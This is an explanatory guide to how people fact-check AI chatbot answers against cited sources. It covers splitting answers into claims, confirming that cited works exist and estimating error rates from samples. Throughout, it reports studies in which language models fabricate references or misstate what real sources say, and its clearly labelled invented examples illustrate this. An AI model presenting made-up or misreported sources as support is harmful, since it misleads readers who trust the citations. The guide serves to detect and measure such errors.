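# Human fact-checking of AI answers against sources: verifying citations and estimating error rates from samples

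## What reviewers check, and how an answer with sources can be wrong

In human fact-checking of AI answers, people compare what a language model has written with the sources it cites. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text a fragment of a word at a time by continuing patterns from their training text. Reviewers may be crowd workers, trained annotators or subject experts. They break an answer into claims, which are statements that can be checked one at a time, and look for each claim in the document, page or passage cited for it. This catches errors in the answers they check, and if those answers are a random sample, it also yields an estimate of how often the system is wrong. A company or research group can use that estimate to decide whether to release a batch of answers.

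Wrong citations are much older than AI. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, cite a review of the medical literature that put the share of citations misreporting their source at 25.4%, and the share doing so seriously at 11.9%. A 2023 audit of four AI search engines, recounted in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), found that 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall) and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence beside them (citation precision). Those engines are long out of date, but researchers still use the two measures.

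### Two ways a reference gets into an answer

A model can write a reference from memory, without consulting any source. It learns in training which words tend to follow which, and references are easy to continue because, as *GhostCite* (2026) points out, academic citations follow a rigid template. For a famous work, the most likely continuation is often the correct one. Research reviewed in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found that accuracy rose with how often a work had been cited. For an obscure work, or where no suitable work exists, the model may still fill in the template. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real journals or conferences paired with titles that no index lists, author lists that use surnames from the right field but match no actual paper, correctly formatted identifiers that lead nowhere,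 and some titles that are near-paraphrases of real ones.

A chatbot may instead search the web and link to pages that the search returned. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also ran controlled tests. At most about 5% of the cited links came from the model's memory, and only 1 to 2% of links looked invented. So the cited page is usually real. A more likely problem is that the page does not contain what the answer attributes to it, or has since gone offline.

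In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguish links to pages that no longer exist from invented links. They call a link hallucinated if it fails to open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, has no copy. If there is an archived copy, they call the dead link stale. Across ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025, they classed 3 to 13% of links as hallucinated. The lower figure from Amani and colleagues may reflect newer systems or different questions.

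A reader often cannot tell whether a given sentence came from a web search or from the model's memory. On the same 1,000 prompts, Amani and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 searched the web for 14% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Answers that draw on a search also contain text from memory. When an automated judge (a model or program that gives the same kind of verdict as a reviewer) checked the claims, at least 15 to 20% matched neither a cited page nor any other page the search had returned.

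### The kinds of failure

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a tree-planting programme helped the town of Eastmere. (The town, the answer and the works it cites are invented.) The chatbot answers: "Eastmere planted 4,000 street trees between 2010 and 2015. On summer afternoons the planted streets are now 2 °C cooler, and households use less electricity. Asthma among children has fallen by a fifth. Most residents want more trees." It gives three references, and a reviewer who checks them finds a problem with every claim.

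| Claim | Reference in the answer | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Eastmere planted 4,000 street trees between 2010 and 2015 | Eastmere Parks Office, *Street Tree Register*, 2014 | The register exists but dates from 2016. It gives the figure 4,000. The office had counted 600 replacement trees twice, so the true number is 3,400 |
| Planted streets are 2 °C cooler on summer afternoons | Okafor and Lind, *Shade and Street Temperature in Eastmere*, 2019 | The study exists. It found 2 °C only on streets with mature trees |
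| Households use less electricity | The same study | The study contains nothing about electricity |
| Childhood asthma has fallen by a fifth | Marsh and Bello, *Urban Canopy and Childhood Asthma*, 2021 | No such work exists |
| Most residents want more trees | None | There is nothing to check the claim against |

The asthma claim cites a fabricated reference, meaning a work that does not exist. Each part of the reference looks fine on its own, which helps such references get past experts too. Liu and colleagues mention nearly 300 papers that contain at least one, all from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025.

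The register is a real work cited with wrong details. The reader can still find it with a little effort, and the wrong year doesn't affect whether it supports the claim. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reviews research that found models get the title right most often and the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, least often. Volume and page numbers are also error-prone. A DOI that leads nowhere is therefore weak evidence that the work is fictitious.

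Okafor and Lind's study is real and the reference to it is correct, but the study doesn't fully support either claim that cites it. Reviewers rate a source's support for a claim as full, partial or none. The electricity claim has no support. The temperature claim has partial support, because the answer applies a finding about streets with mature trees to all the planted streets.

There are many ways to misreport a real work. Liu and colleagues distinguish nine: a changed number, a changed name or other specific detail, a reversed finding, a garbled technical term, a claim broader than the source, a claim narrower than the source, a source that covers only part of the claim, a source with nothing on it at all, and a remainder that fits nowhere else. A side-by-side reading of the words exposes a changed number. A claim that is slightly too broad is harder to catch, since the reviewer has to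 understand what the source established and for which cases. (Liu and colleagues wrote many of their faulty examples on purpose, so the mix in their collection is no guide to how common each kind is.)

The sentence about residents has no citation, but the model may still have taken it from a source. Amani and colleagues found that 14 to 53% of claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched a page that the search had returned but the answer never cited. Claims that matched no page deserve more suspicion. An automated judge gave them an average of 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy on ChatGPT, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

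The remaining error is the tree count, which is wrong in the official register itself. The model found a relevant source and reported its figure faithfully, and its only mistake here was the date in the reference.

### Verifiability and truth

A claim is verifiable if the source cited for it supports it, whether or not the claim is true. The Eastmere tree count is verifiable but false. No cited source supports the asthma claim, but it is true if the local hospital's records do show a drop of a fifth.

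Many checking protocols cover only verifiability. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) gives annotators typical instructions. A statement is attributable if the document contains or implies all of its information, not attributable if some is missing, and contradictory if some conflicts with the document. These definitions don't require the document to be correct.

Reviewers check answers only against the cited source mainly because this makes the task finite. A reviewer with the register open can settle whether it contains the figure 4,000. To settle whether Eastmere planted 4,000 trees, they would need other records or a walk round the town, and a rule for when to stop looking. Two reviewers who read the same passage can also compare verdicts directly. If they set out to establish the truth, they may disagree only because they consulted different evidence. A verifiable answer is useful even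 when it is false, because a reader can trace the mistake to the register and correct it there. The drawback is that this kind of protocol passes the tree count even if the register is wrong.

How much gets through this way depends on the quality of the sources. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured that quality separately from whether the sources supported the answers. The researchers put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search and had an automated judge rate 761,495 citations. The answer distorted the source in 30.6% of them, and the source was of an unsuitable type for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question, in 27.1%. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misreported its sources 42.3% of the time, while for a Claude Haiku model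 the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A test of support alone would have ranked the Haiku model far ahead of GPT-5 and missed how often it cited unsuitable sources.

The 27.1% shows how much reviewers can miss if they check only whether the cited page supports the claim. It doesn't estimate how many claims are false, because an unsuitable source can still be right. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, no current benchmark covers every step from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

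### Why the checking falls to reviewers

Readers could open the links and check all this themselves, but surveys and experiments suggest that most seldom do.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of survey respondents across 27 countries and territories said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original news sources, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news. Press Gazette, a trade publication, gives the share among those users as 42%, which is consistent with the 4%, since 42% of 9% is a little under 4%. For the AI summaries above search results, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 33% of those who saw them said they always or often click the links, and 37% said sometimes.

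People may overstate such habits. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British study by the polling company Ipsos in which only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click even one media link in an answer. A publishers' association launched the study, and publishers have a stake in the result because they depend on traffic. But observed behaviour is consistent with it. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, reports that people who saw an AI summary clicked through to other websites less than people who did not. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) recorded how 12 students used the references when judging the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The highest click rate was about 12%, for ChatGPT, while satisfaction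 mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are a very small sample, but they left most of the sources unopened even though their task was to assess accuracy.

Trust seems to be part of the explanation. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check an answer against other sources. In a nine-country survey summarised in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), 75% of those who asked AI factual questions trusted the answers. If the experiment generalises, the people who rely most on these answers are the least likely to check them. However, the Reuters Institute found that chatbot users who do click through are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news. But opening a page is not the same as comparing it with a claim, and most readers will probably not check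 an error that remains at release.

### From one answer to a batch

The work of reviewers runs through seven steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Confirm that each cited work exists.
3. Judge whether the source supports the claim fully, partially or not at all.
4. Record each verdict, with the passage that settled it.
5. Sample: choose at random which answers to check when there are too many to check them all.
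6. Score the results, giving more weight to errors that could do more harm.
7. Decide whether to release the batch, hold it back or check further.

The splitting, confirming, judging and recording steps apply to one answer at a time, and the remaining steps apply to the whole batch. In practice, a team draws its sample first and then checks each answer in it.

In statistics, the population is the full set of answers or claims the team wants to learn about, such as every answer a chatbot gave last month. Its definition matters because the same behaviour can have very different rates in different populations, as with the 4% and the 42% in the Reuters Institute's survey. A random sample is chosen from the population by chance, in the simplest case with every member equally likely to be picked. Answers that users complained about are not a random sample, and would make the system look worse than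 it is.

The error rate is the share of items in the population that are wrong, and both the item and the definition of "wrong" need to be stated. In the Eastmere answer, four of the five claims lack full support (80%), and one of the three references is fabricated (33%). If the item is a whole answer, the rate is 100%, because the only answer checked contains an error. None of these figures counts the tree total as an error, although it is false.

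A sample gives only an estimate of the error rate, since another sample would have contained somewhat different items. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the sample, that expresses this uncertainty. Rao and colleagues tested 336 links from GPT-4.1 and found that 5.4% did not open, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 7.7%. For a Google agent that writes long research reports, they found that 18.5% of 11,309 links did not open, and the larger sample gave a much narrower interval, from 17.8 to 19.2%. "95%" means that if a team drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance differences between samples. If reviewers misjudge claims, or if the sample comes from the wrong population, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true rate.

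## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

The first step turns a paragraph into a list of claims. Suppose someone asks the chatbot who ran the tree-planting programme in Eastmere, the invented town from the previous section. It answers: "The town's Parks Office ran it under Ada Quill, a botanist. It planted limes and maples and finished a year early. Trees cool the air as water evaporates from their leaves. It was a wonderful achievement." The first two sentences cite a history of the Parks Office, and the other two cite nothing. A reviewer might write down seven claims:

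1. The Eastmere Parks Office ran Eastmere's tree-planting programme.
2. Ada Quill led Eastmere's tree-planting programme.
3. Ada Quill is a botanist.
4. Eastmere's tree-planting programme planted limes.
5. Eastmere's tree-planting programme planted maples.
6. Eastmere's tree-planting programme finished a year early.
7. Trees cool the air as water evaporates from their leaves.

The remark about a wonderful achievement is an opinion, so it contains no claim to check. The history calls Quill an engineer, which contradicts claim 3. Claim 7 has no source. The history supports the other five claims.

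### The answer, the sentence and the single fact

The reviewer could instead have given one verdict on the whole answer, or one on each sentence. If an item counts as wrong whenever its cited sources don't fully support it, the error rate depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit | Items with something to check | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 3 | 2 | 67% |
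| Single claim | 7 | 2 | 29% |

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, judged each output as a whole, reasoning that one unsupported part makes the whole output unsupported. This method is simple and suits a reader who will rely on everything in the answer, but it gives an answer with one small error the same verdict as one that is mostly invented. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, judged each sentence separately and found that 51.5% were fully supported.

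Scoring answers by single facts became common with *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), although researchers who evaluate summaries had used similar units since 2004. Min and colleagues define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. An answer's FActScore is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it doesn't decline. The team asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had freelancers check the facts against Wikipedia. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%.

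Min and colleagues argued against checking whole sentences because a sentence often mixes right and wrong. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported facts. They thought that labeling such sentences "partially supported" was subjective and likely to produce disagreement. Splitting sentences into single claims replaces many of these partial verdicts with separate verdicts of fully supported or unsupported, but some remain. The claim that Eastmere's planted streets are 2 °C cooler was already a single claim, and its source still supported it only for streets with mature trees.

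FActScore weights every fact equally and assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself. It also doesn't penalize omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession.

Later methods kept the basic idea but changed which facts count. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes the main steps. FActScore's way of extracting facts was specific to biographies. SAFE (2024) extended it to other subjects, rewrote vague claims and removed irrelevant ones. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to do so.

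It is less clear whether splitting an answer into smaller claims makes the verdicts more accurate, and the evidence comes mostly from automated judges. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a judge can pass a three-part claim because strong evidence for two parts outweighs the evidence against the third. It proposes judging each part separately and combining the verdicts by a fixed rule. The whole claim is contradicted if any part is contradicted, undecided if no part is contradicted but at least one is undecided, and supported only if every part is supported. However, *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting took two to four times as much computation and did not consistently improve accuracy. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) may explain why. Splitting helped when each part came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when every part came with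 the same evidence for the whole claim. If this also holds for human reviewers, they should look for a separate passage for each claim.

### From claim errors to answer errors

A low error rate per claim can mean a high error rate per answer when answers contain many claims. If each claim has probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, an answer with n claims has no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

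If 2% of claims are wrong and each answer contains 30 claims, the share of answers with at least one wrong claim is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Thirty is realistic, since Min and colleagues counted 26 to 41 facts per biography, depending on the system. At the same error rate, a sentence with four claims has about an 8% chance of containing an error. Halving the error rate per claim to 1% only reduces the share of faulty 30-claim answers to 26%. Reducing that share to 5% would require an error rate of about one claim in 600.

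The same system can therefore be described as "2% wrong" or "45% wrong", depending on whether one counts claims or answers. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so the true share of faulty answers is lower than the formula gives. The section on estimating an error rate covers this dependence.

The formula also implies that the most informative unit to judge depends on the error rate. At ChatGPT's 2023 error rate, nearly every biography of that length would contain an error, so judging whole answers could hardly have distinguished a bad model from a worse one. Judging whole answers distinguishes models well when the error rate is 1 or 2%.

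### Making a claim readable on its own

A claim taken out of its paragraph often loses context that it needs to be understood. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a conversation about George Harrison of the Beatles. A user asks for his first solo album, and the system names *Wonderwall Music*, from November 1968. When the user asks how old he was at its release, the system replies that "he was 25 years old". No one can check that sentence alone, because it doesn't identify "he". Replacing the pronoun gives "George Harrison was 25 years old", which still leaves out when he was that age. The full statement is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A source that gives his birth date and the month of the album's release can support it.

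A sentence passes Rashkin and colleagues' test if a reader can interpret it knowing only when it was written, as with "George Harrison died over 15 years ago." If the meaning is unclear even with the surrounding conversation, the reviewer should record the sentence as uninterpretable rather than guess. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators decide whether a sentence was interpretable before they saw the source. This was the first stage of a two-stage judgment described in a later section.

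An extracted claim can seem complete but lack the context needed to check it. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashes with the host's views. Someone might extract the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", and a checker could then find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence contained no error.

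They propose adding context only where it could change the verdict. To test a claim, they write a second version with as much context as possible, look for evidence for each version separately, and compare the results. For example, a claim that "the court" secured George W. Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount doesn't need to name the court, because only one fits. Their splitting program, Claimify, puts inferred context in square brackets so that a checker can see what the original sentence didn't state. Reviewers could easily do the same.

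Each detail added to a claim for context is also a chance to misstate the answer. In the tests reported by *TriQua* (2026), VeriScore produced the most claims that could stand alone, but its claims were less often faithful to the original text. The order of the steps may also matter. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared the output of several procedures with lists of facts that people had written for 635 examples. The closest match came from restoring the context first and then splitting one sentence at a time.

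### Which statements need checking

Questions, instructions, opinions and hypothetical examples make no claim that a source could settle. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that counting hypothetical examples can penalise a model unfairly. The share of sentences left to check varies between sets of answers. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators found a factual claim in 63% of sentences from a Microsoft chatbot, while in *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) 277 of 311 sentences, or 89%, were worth checking. Sorting sentences this way takes practice. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among Metropolitansky and Larson's three annotators rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one.

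Teams differ more over statements that are factual but obvious, such as the claim that evaporation from leaves cools the air. Under a strict rule, every statement about the outside world counts as a claim to check. The evaporation claim would then fail because it has no source, even though it is true.

The main reason to be strict is consistency. What counts as common knowledge depends on the reader, and a botanist would skip claims that a lawyer would look up. Metropolitansky and Larson consider "check-worthiness", the usual term for whether a claim deserves checking, to be subjective. If reviewers each apply their own standard, two error rates may differ only because different people did the checking. A strict rule also makes reviewers check false claims they would otherwise accept because they sound familiar.

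Under looser rules, checkers skip common knowledge, or rank claims by public interest or potential harm and check only the highest-ranked. This leaves more time for the claims most likely to matter and avoids penalizing an answer for omitting a citation that no careful human writer would have supplied. In the Eastmere answer, skipping the evaporation claim lowers the error rate from 29% to 17% of claims (one in six) and from 67% to 50% of sentences, although the text is unchanged.

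The strict rule seems the better default for comparing systems or tracking one system over time. A team that mainly wants to find dangerous mistakes has good reason to prefer a looser one. Reviewers can also check every claim and tag the obvious ones, so that the team can report the error rate under each rule.

Checkers also need a rule for deciding which claims are relevant. Amatya and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The scoring method gave credit for those claims, which were true but irrelevant. Across the models that answered at length, removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points. Amatya and colleagues treat those drops as upper limits because the automatic filter often removed relevant claims.

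### How splitting goes wrong

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses one faulty sentence to illustrate several mistakes in splitting text into claims: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." If the list of claims contains only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician," it omits the false nationality, and the sentence gets a perfect score. If the list adds "Charles Babbage was a dancer," the score penalizes the model for something it never wrote. The claim "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" needs further splitting because it combines a true occupation with a false nationality.

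Splitting can also go too far. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires a claim to be indivisible, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that there is no clear point at which to stop dividing. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can become a claim about each state, and eventually "California exists". Such trivial claims are nearly always true, so they lower the measured error rate. Overlapping claims can raise it. If the Eastmere list also contained "The botanist Ada Quill led the programme", one mistake about her profession would count twice. A workable rule is to split only where a source could support one part and not the other.

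Wanner and colleagues used seven methods to split the same biographies, written by 12 models, into claims. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44. One method, which relied on a grammatical parser and produced claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights, gave an average FActScore of 24%, while the other six gave averages between 33% and 35%. The choice among reasonable methods may therefore have little effect on the average, but a poor method can change even the ranking of models. The parser method put ChatGPT slightly ahead of GPT-4, while every other method put GPT-4 ahead. They recommend comparing each claim with the original sentence and deleting any that the sentence doesn't make.

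That comparison can't detect true claims that mislead when combined. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) show a biography of "Dick Hanley" that combines a swimmer's birth year with the death date of an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports every fact, so the FActScore is 100%, yet no such man existed. Their corrected score groups the facts a reader would take to be about one person and checks the whole group against one person's page. When people applied it to biographies of 500 ambiguous names, two of the three models tested mixed people up, and the corrected scores were 8 to 16% lower. Ambiguous names are a deliberately hard case, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary answers.

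Splitting can also drop the links between claims. If an answer says that asthma fell because the town planted trees, a reviewer who lists only the planting and the fall leaves out the most doubtful claim, that the first caused the second. There may be no general safeguard against such losses. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees splitting preserves truth. It adds that even a logically sound claim can mislead, because readers infer more than it states. Reviewers should therefore reread the whole paragraph after judging its parts.

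### How well programs split answers

Programs now do much of the splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other methods on a Microsoft chatbot's answers, using the same language model for all four:

| Method | Claims faithful to the text | Checkable information captured | Sentences without a factual claim correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99% | 88% | 88% |
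| VeriScore | 99% | 56% | 98% |
| SAFE | 97% | 87% | 7% |
| DnD | 89% | 92% | 3% |

The claims VeriScore extracted were accurate, but it missed almost half of what needed checking. DnD missed little, but it extracted claims from nearly every sentence, including opinions. Neither DnD nor SAFE has instructions for sentences with nothing to check. Claimify had the best balance, in a test its own developers designed.

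*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a smaller test, in which two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. All but one were faithful to the answer, 96.8% could be understood on their own, and only three claims were missing. The answers covered biographies and topics in science and geography, which may be easier to split than argument or advice.

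People and programs also split answers differently. In *Factcheck-Bench*, they produced different numbers of claims for 66 of the 277 sentences worth checking, and the program usually produced more. A program's results may vary from one run to the next. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half. They also had two people inspect 300 extracted items, and both judged that 24 of them, such as bare song titles, were not claims.

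Small differences like these matter little for an average over thousands of claims, but they can change the verdict on a single answer. Min and colleagues had a program propose the list of claims and people revise it, which saves typing and leaves the decision with the reviewer. Some newer tools deliver a claim-by-claim list with the answer, as *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does for legal questions. A team comparing two systems should split both sets of answers with the same method and keep the lists, so that a second reviewer can judge the same claims.

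## Confirming that a cited work exists

Before judging whether a source supports a claim, a reviewer has to establish that the source exists. The check has four steps:

1. Open the link or identifier given in the reference.
2. Search for the exact title in several databases, such as Google Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex, plus a specialist one such as PubMed for medicine.
3. Compare the authors, year, journal or conference, volume and pages with any record that turns up.
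4. Decide whether the reference is fabricated, describes a real work with wrong details, or describes a work that is merely hard to find.

The journal's own archive often settles whether a cited work exists. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how *Nature*'s news team checked suspicious references by hand. The team tried the link or DOI first, then searched the web, and if neither led to the work, looked through the archive of the journal named in the reference. A complete table of contents can show that the journal never published the work, while a failed search shows only that a database has no record of it.

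Comparing the details requires rules about how much mismatch to tolerate. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives rules that its checking program follows and that reviewers could also use. The title of an academic work must match word for word, ignoring only case, punctuation, spacing and hyphens. Initials can stand for authors' full names and the list can stop at "et al.", but the reference fails if other people have clearly replaced some of the authors. The year can be off by up to two if the work first appeared as a preprint, a version posted before formal publication. For a web page, the cited title only has to appear as a heading or describe the page faithfully.

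### A reference assembled from real parts

Many fabricated references combine pieces of genuine ones. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells citation-checking software, calls these "Frankenstein" citations. Naddaf and Quill examine a model's reference to a paper called "Single-session interventions for mental health". The listed first author works on that subject and has published with the listed co-authors. The journal is real, the volume and page numbers are plausible, and the DOI begins the way that journal's DOIs do. But the DOI doesn't resolve, and the paper doesn't exist.

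The fabricated asthma reference in the Eastmere answer could have been built the same way. Suppose the full reference read "Marsh, T. and Bello, R. (2021). Urban Canopy and Childhood Asthma. *Journal of Town Health*, 14, 201–219", followed by a DOI.

| Part of the reference | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| DOI | It opens a different paper in the same journal, about traffic noise |
| Title | No database lists it. The closest matches are Marsh's "Urban Canopy and Summer Heat" and Bello's "Childhood Asthma near Main Roads" |
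| Authors | Both are real researchers, but they have never published together |
| Journal, year and volume | The journal exists, and volume 14 came out in 2021 |
| Pages | Page 201 is in the middle of one article and page 219 is in the middle of another |

The wrong DOI is only weak evidence of fabrication, since models often give wrong DOIs for real works. The failed title search is stronger evidence, and the contents list of volume 14 is conclusive because it has no such article. The reviewer should still consider whether the reference is a garbled citation of Bello's paper. That paper has a different title and journal and no co-author, so the reference doesn't identify it, and the verdict is "fabricated".

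*GhostCite* describes a reference that looked just as bad at first. Searches of Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science index, returned nothing for "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". After a longer search, the researchers found the real work, a paper by the same two authors at the same conference. Its title spells out the abbreviations and adds a long subtitle. A search by author and conference can find a real work cited with wrong details when a title search fails.

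Some references are hard to classify as either fabricated or merely inaccurate. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found that a dentistry paper had cited him for a work he didn't recognise. The title resembled one of his preprints, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI didn't lead to the preprint. The dentistry journal later corrected the reference to cite the preprint. A workable rule is to call a reference fabricated only if no single real work fits it well enough for a reader to identify. Under that rule, the reference to Cabanac's work was inaccurate rather than fabricated.

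If the reviewer can't inspect the journal's archive, the right verdict is "unconfirmed". The *Nature* team manually checked the 100 most suspicious publications in its sample. It found that 65 had at least one invalid reference and 22 cited only genuine works. The other 13 remained unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English. A team can report one rate that counts the unconfirmed cases as fabricated and another that doesn't, which would be 78% and 65% for these 100 publications.

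### Where the check goes wrong

A DOI or web link can mislead a reviewer about whether a cited work exists. Naddaf and Quill cite an experiment in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote six literature reviews with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were fabricated, and 45% of the genuine ones contained errors, often in the DOI. Even when a DOI opens, it may belong to a different paper, so the reviewer still has to compare titles. If a web link is dead, the reviewer should search the Wayback Machine before calling the source invented.

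Databases also miss many genuine works. In *GhostCite*, a program compared the titles of 2.2 million references in conference papers with database records and flagged 2,530 that it couldn't match. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking each flagged reference by hand at least twice. Of these references, 1,301 were real academic works and another 490 pointed to websites, software and other non-academic sources. Only 739 (29%) were invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had wrong details. Counting every flagged reference as invalid would have overstated the problem more than threefold.

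Google Scholar has the opposite problem, because it lists some works found only in other papers' reference lists. A false reference can therefore get its own entry once the paper containing it comes out. *GhostCite* describes a supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips with thermal maps. Google Scholar lists it only as a work cited by other papers, the volume and page numbers don't fit the journal, and the journal's archive doesn't contain it. The researchers suspect that some such references point to internal documents that outsiders can't see. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that such Google Scholar entries have multiplied since 2024. Reviewers should therefore insist on a publisher's page, an abstract or the work itself. Shi and colleagues' rules likewise reject a match if the only evidence is another paper's bibliography.

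Even a heavily cited reference can be wrong. *GhostCite* found a real paper, "AugMix", cited under the same incorrect title in 16 of the papers it covered, and Google Scholar counts 220 citations under that title. The researchers traced the wrong title to its probable source, the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. Authors who copied the title from there made an error that did not involve AI.

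### How often fabricated references reach print

Models can fabricate a large share of the references they give when asked for a list. *GhostCite* asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for references in 40 areas of computer science, and between 14% and 95% were invalid, depending on the model. The invalid share rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, so a reviewer short of time could start with the most recent ones. Rates in published papers are far lower, presumably because authors and editors remove many of the false references and most authors don't take their whole reference list from a model.

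Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, became interested in the subject after nearly publishing a false reference. In an interview by 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, he said he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked every citation. The chatbot had still added a reference to a work that didn't exist, which the journal's editor caught.

Topaz and colleagues published their audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered open-access papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) gives the totals as 2,471,758 papers and 125.6 million references. The team kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each work it lists, and excluded the other 23%.

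CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an automated check that retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and measured how closely it matched the details in the citing paper. Mismatches went through a series of filters to remove false alarms. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the researchers used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as informally shortened titles. The software then searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the four had the work, and as a reference error if the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else.

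The filters mattered because fabricated references were rare. The audit found 4,046 among the 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. A check that wrongly flagged 0.1% of genuine references would have produced about 97,000 false alarms, or 24 for every fabricated reference. Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the project's hardest technical problem.

The team estimated the precision of its check, meaning the share of flagged references that really are fabricated, at 91%. (This differs from citation precision, defined earlier.) If the 91% applies to the final count, about 3,700 of the 4,046 references are fabricated and about 360 are false alarms. Precision doesn't show how many fabricated references the software missed. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the validation didn't estimate sensitivity, the share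 of fabricated references the software catches. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter also left out considerable detail about its methods.

The Slop News' *97 million citations scanned fake references surged 12 fold* reports that Topaz calls the count a lower bound, probably mainly because the audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried a wrong one. Many others may be among the 28.5 million references that the team set aside. The audit also left out papers behind paywalls, and a false entry in Google Scholar could make a fabricated reference look real.

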